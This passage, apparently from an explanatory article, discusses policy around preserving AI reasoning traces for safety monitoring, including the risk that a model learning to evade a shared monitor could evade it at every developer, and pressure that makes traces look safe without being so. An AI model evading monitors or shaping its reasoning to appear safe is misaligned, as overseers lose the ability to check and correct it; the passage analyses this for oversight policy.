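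A common standard can also spread the same mistake to every developer. If they all used the same monitor, a model that learned to evade it could evade it everywhere. AISI described a smaller version of this risk, within one model family. Korbak and colleagues are concerned that a firm commitment to preserve traces in their present form could prevent better safety methods. For example, training a model's reasoning directly might improve its behaviour, even if its trace became somewhat less informative.

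Large companies would probably have the most influence over any agreement. Staff from several of them co-wrote the position paper, but nobody from xAI or a Chinese developer did. A ban on cheaper designs could be hardest on companies with little computing power, while the largest could absorb the cost. The largest companies also have a reason to keep their models' reasoning hidden, because hiding it makes the models harder to copy. They could agree to keep traces readable for their own monitors without letting outsiders see them. Korbak and colleagues took no position on showing traces to users. Users might spot problems, but their complaints might also push developers to make the traces look safe.
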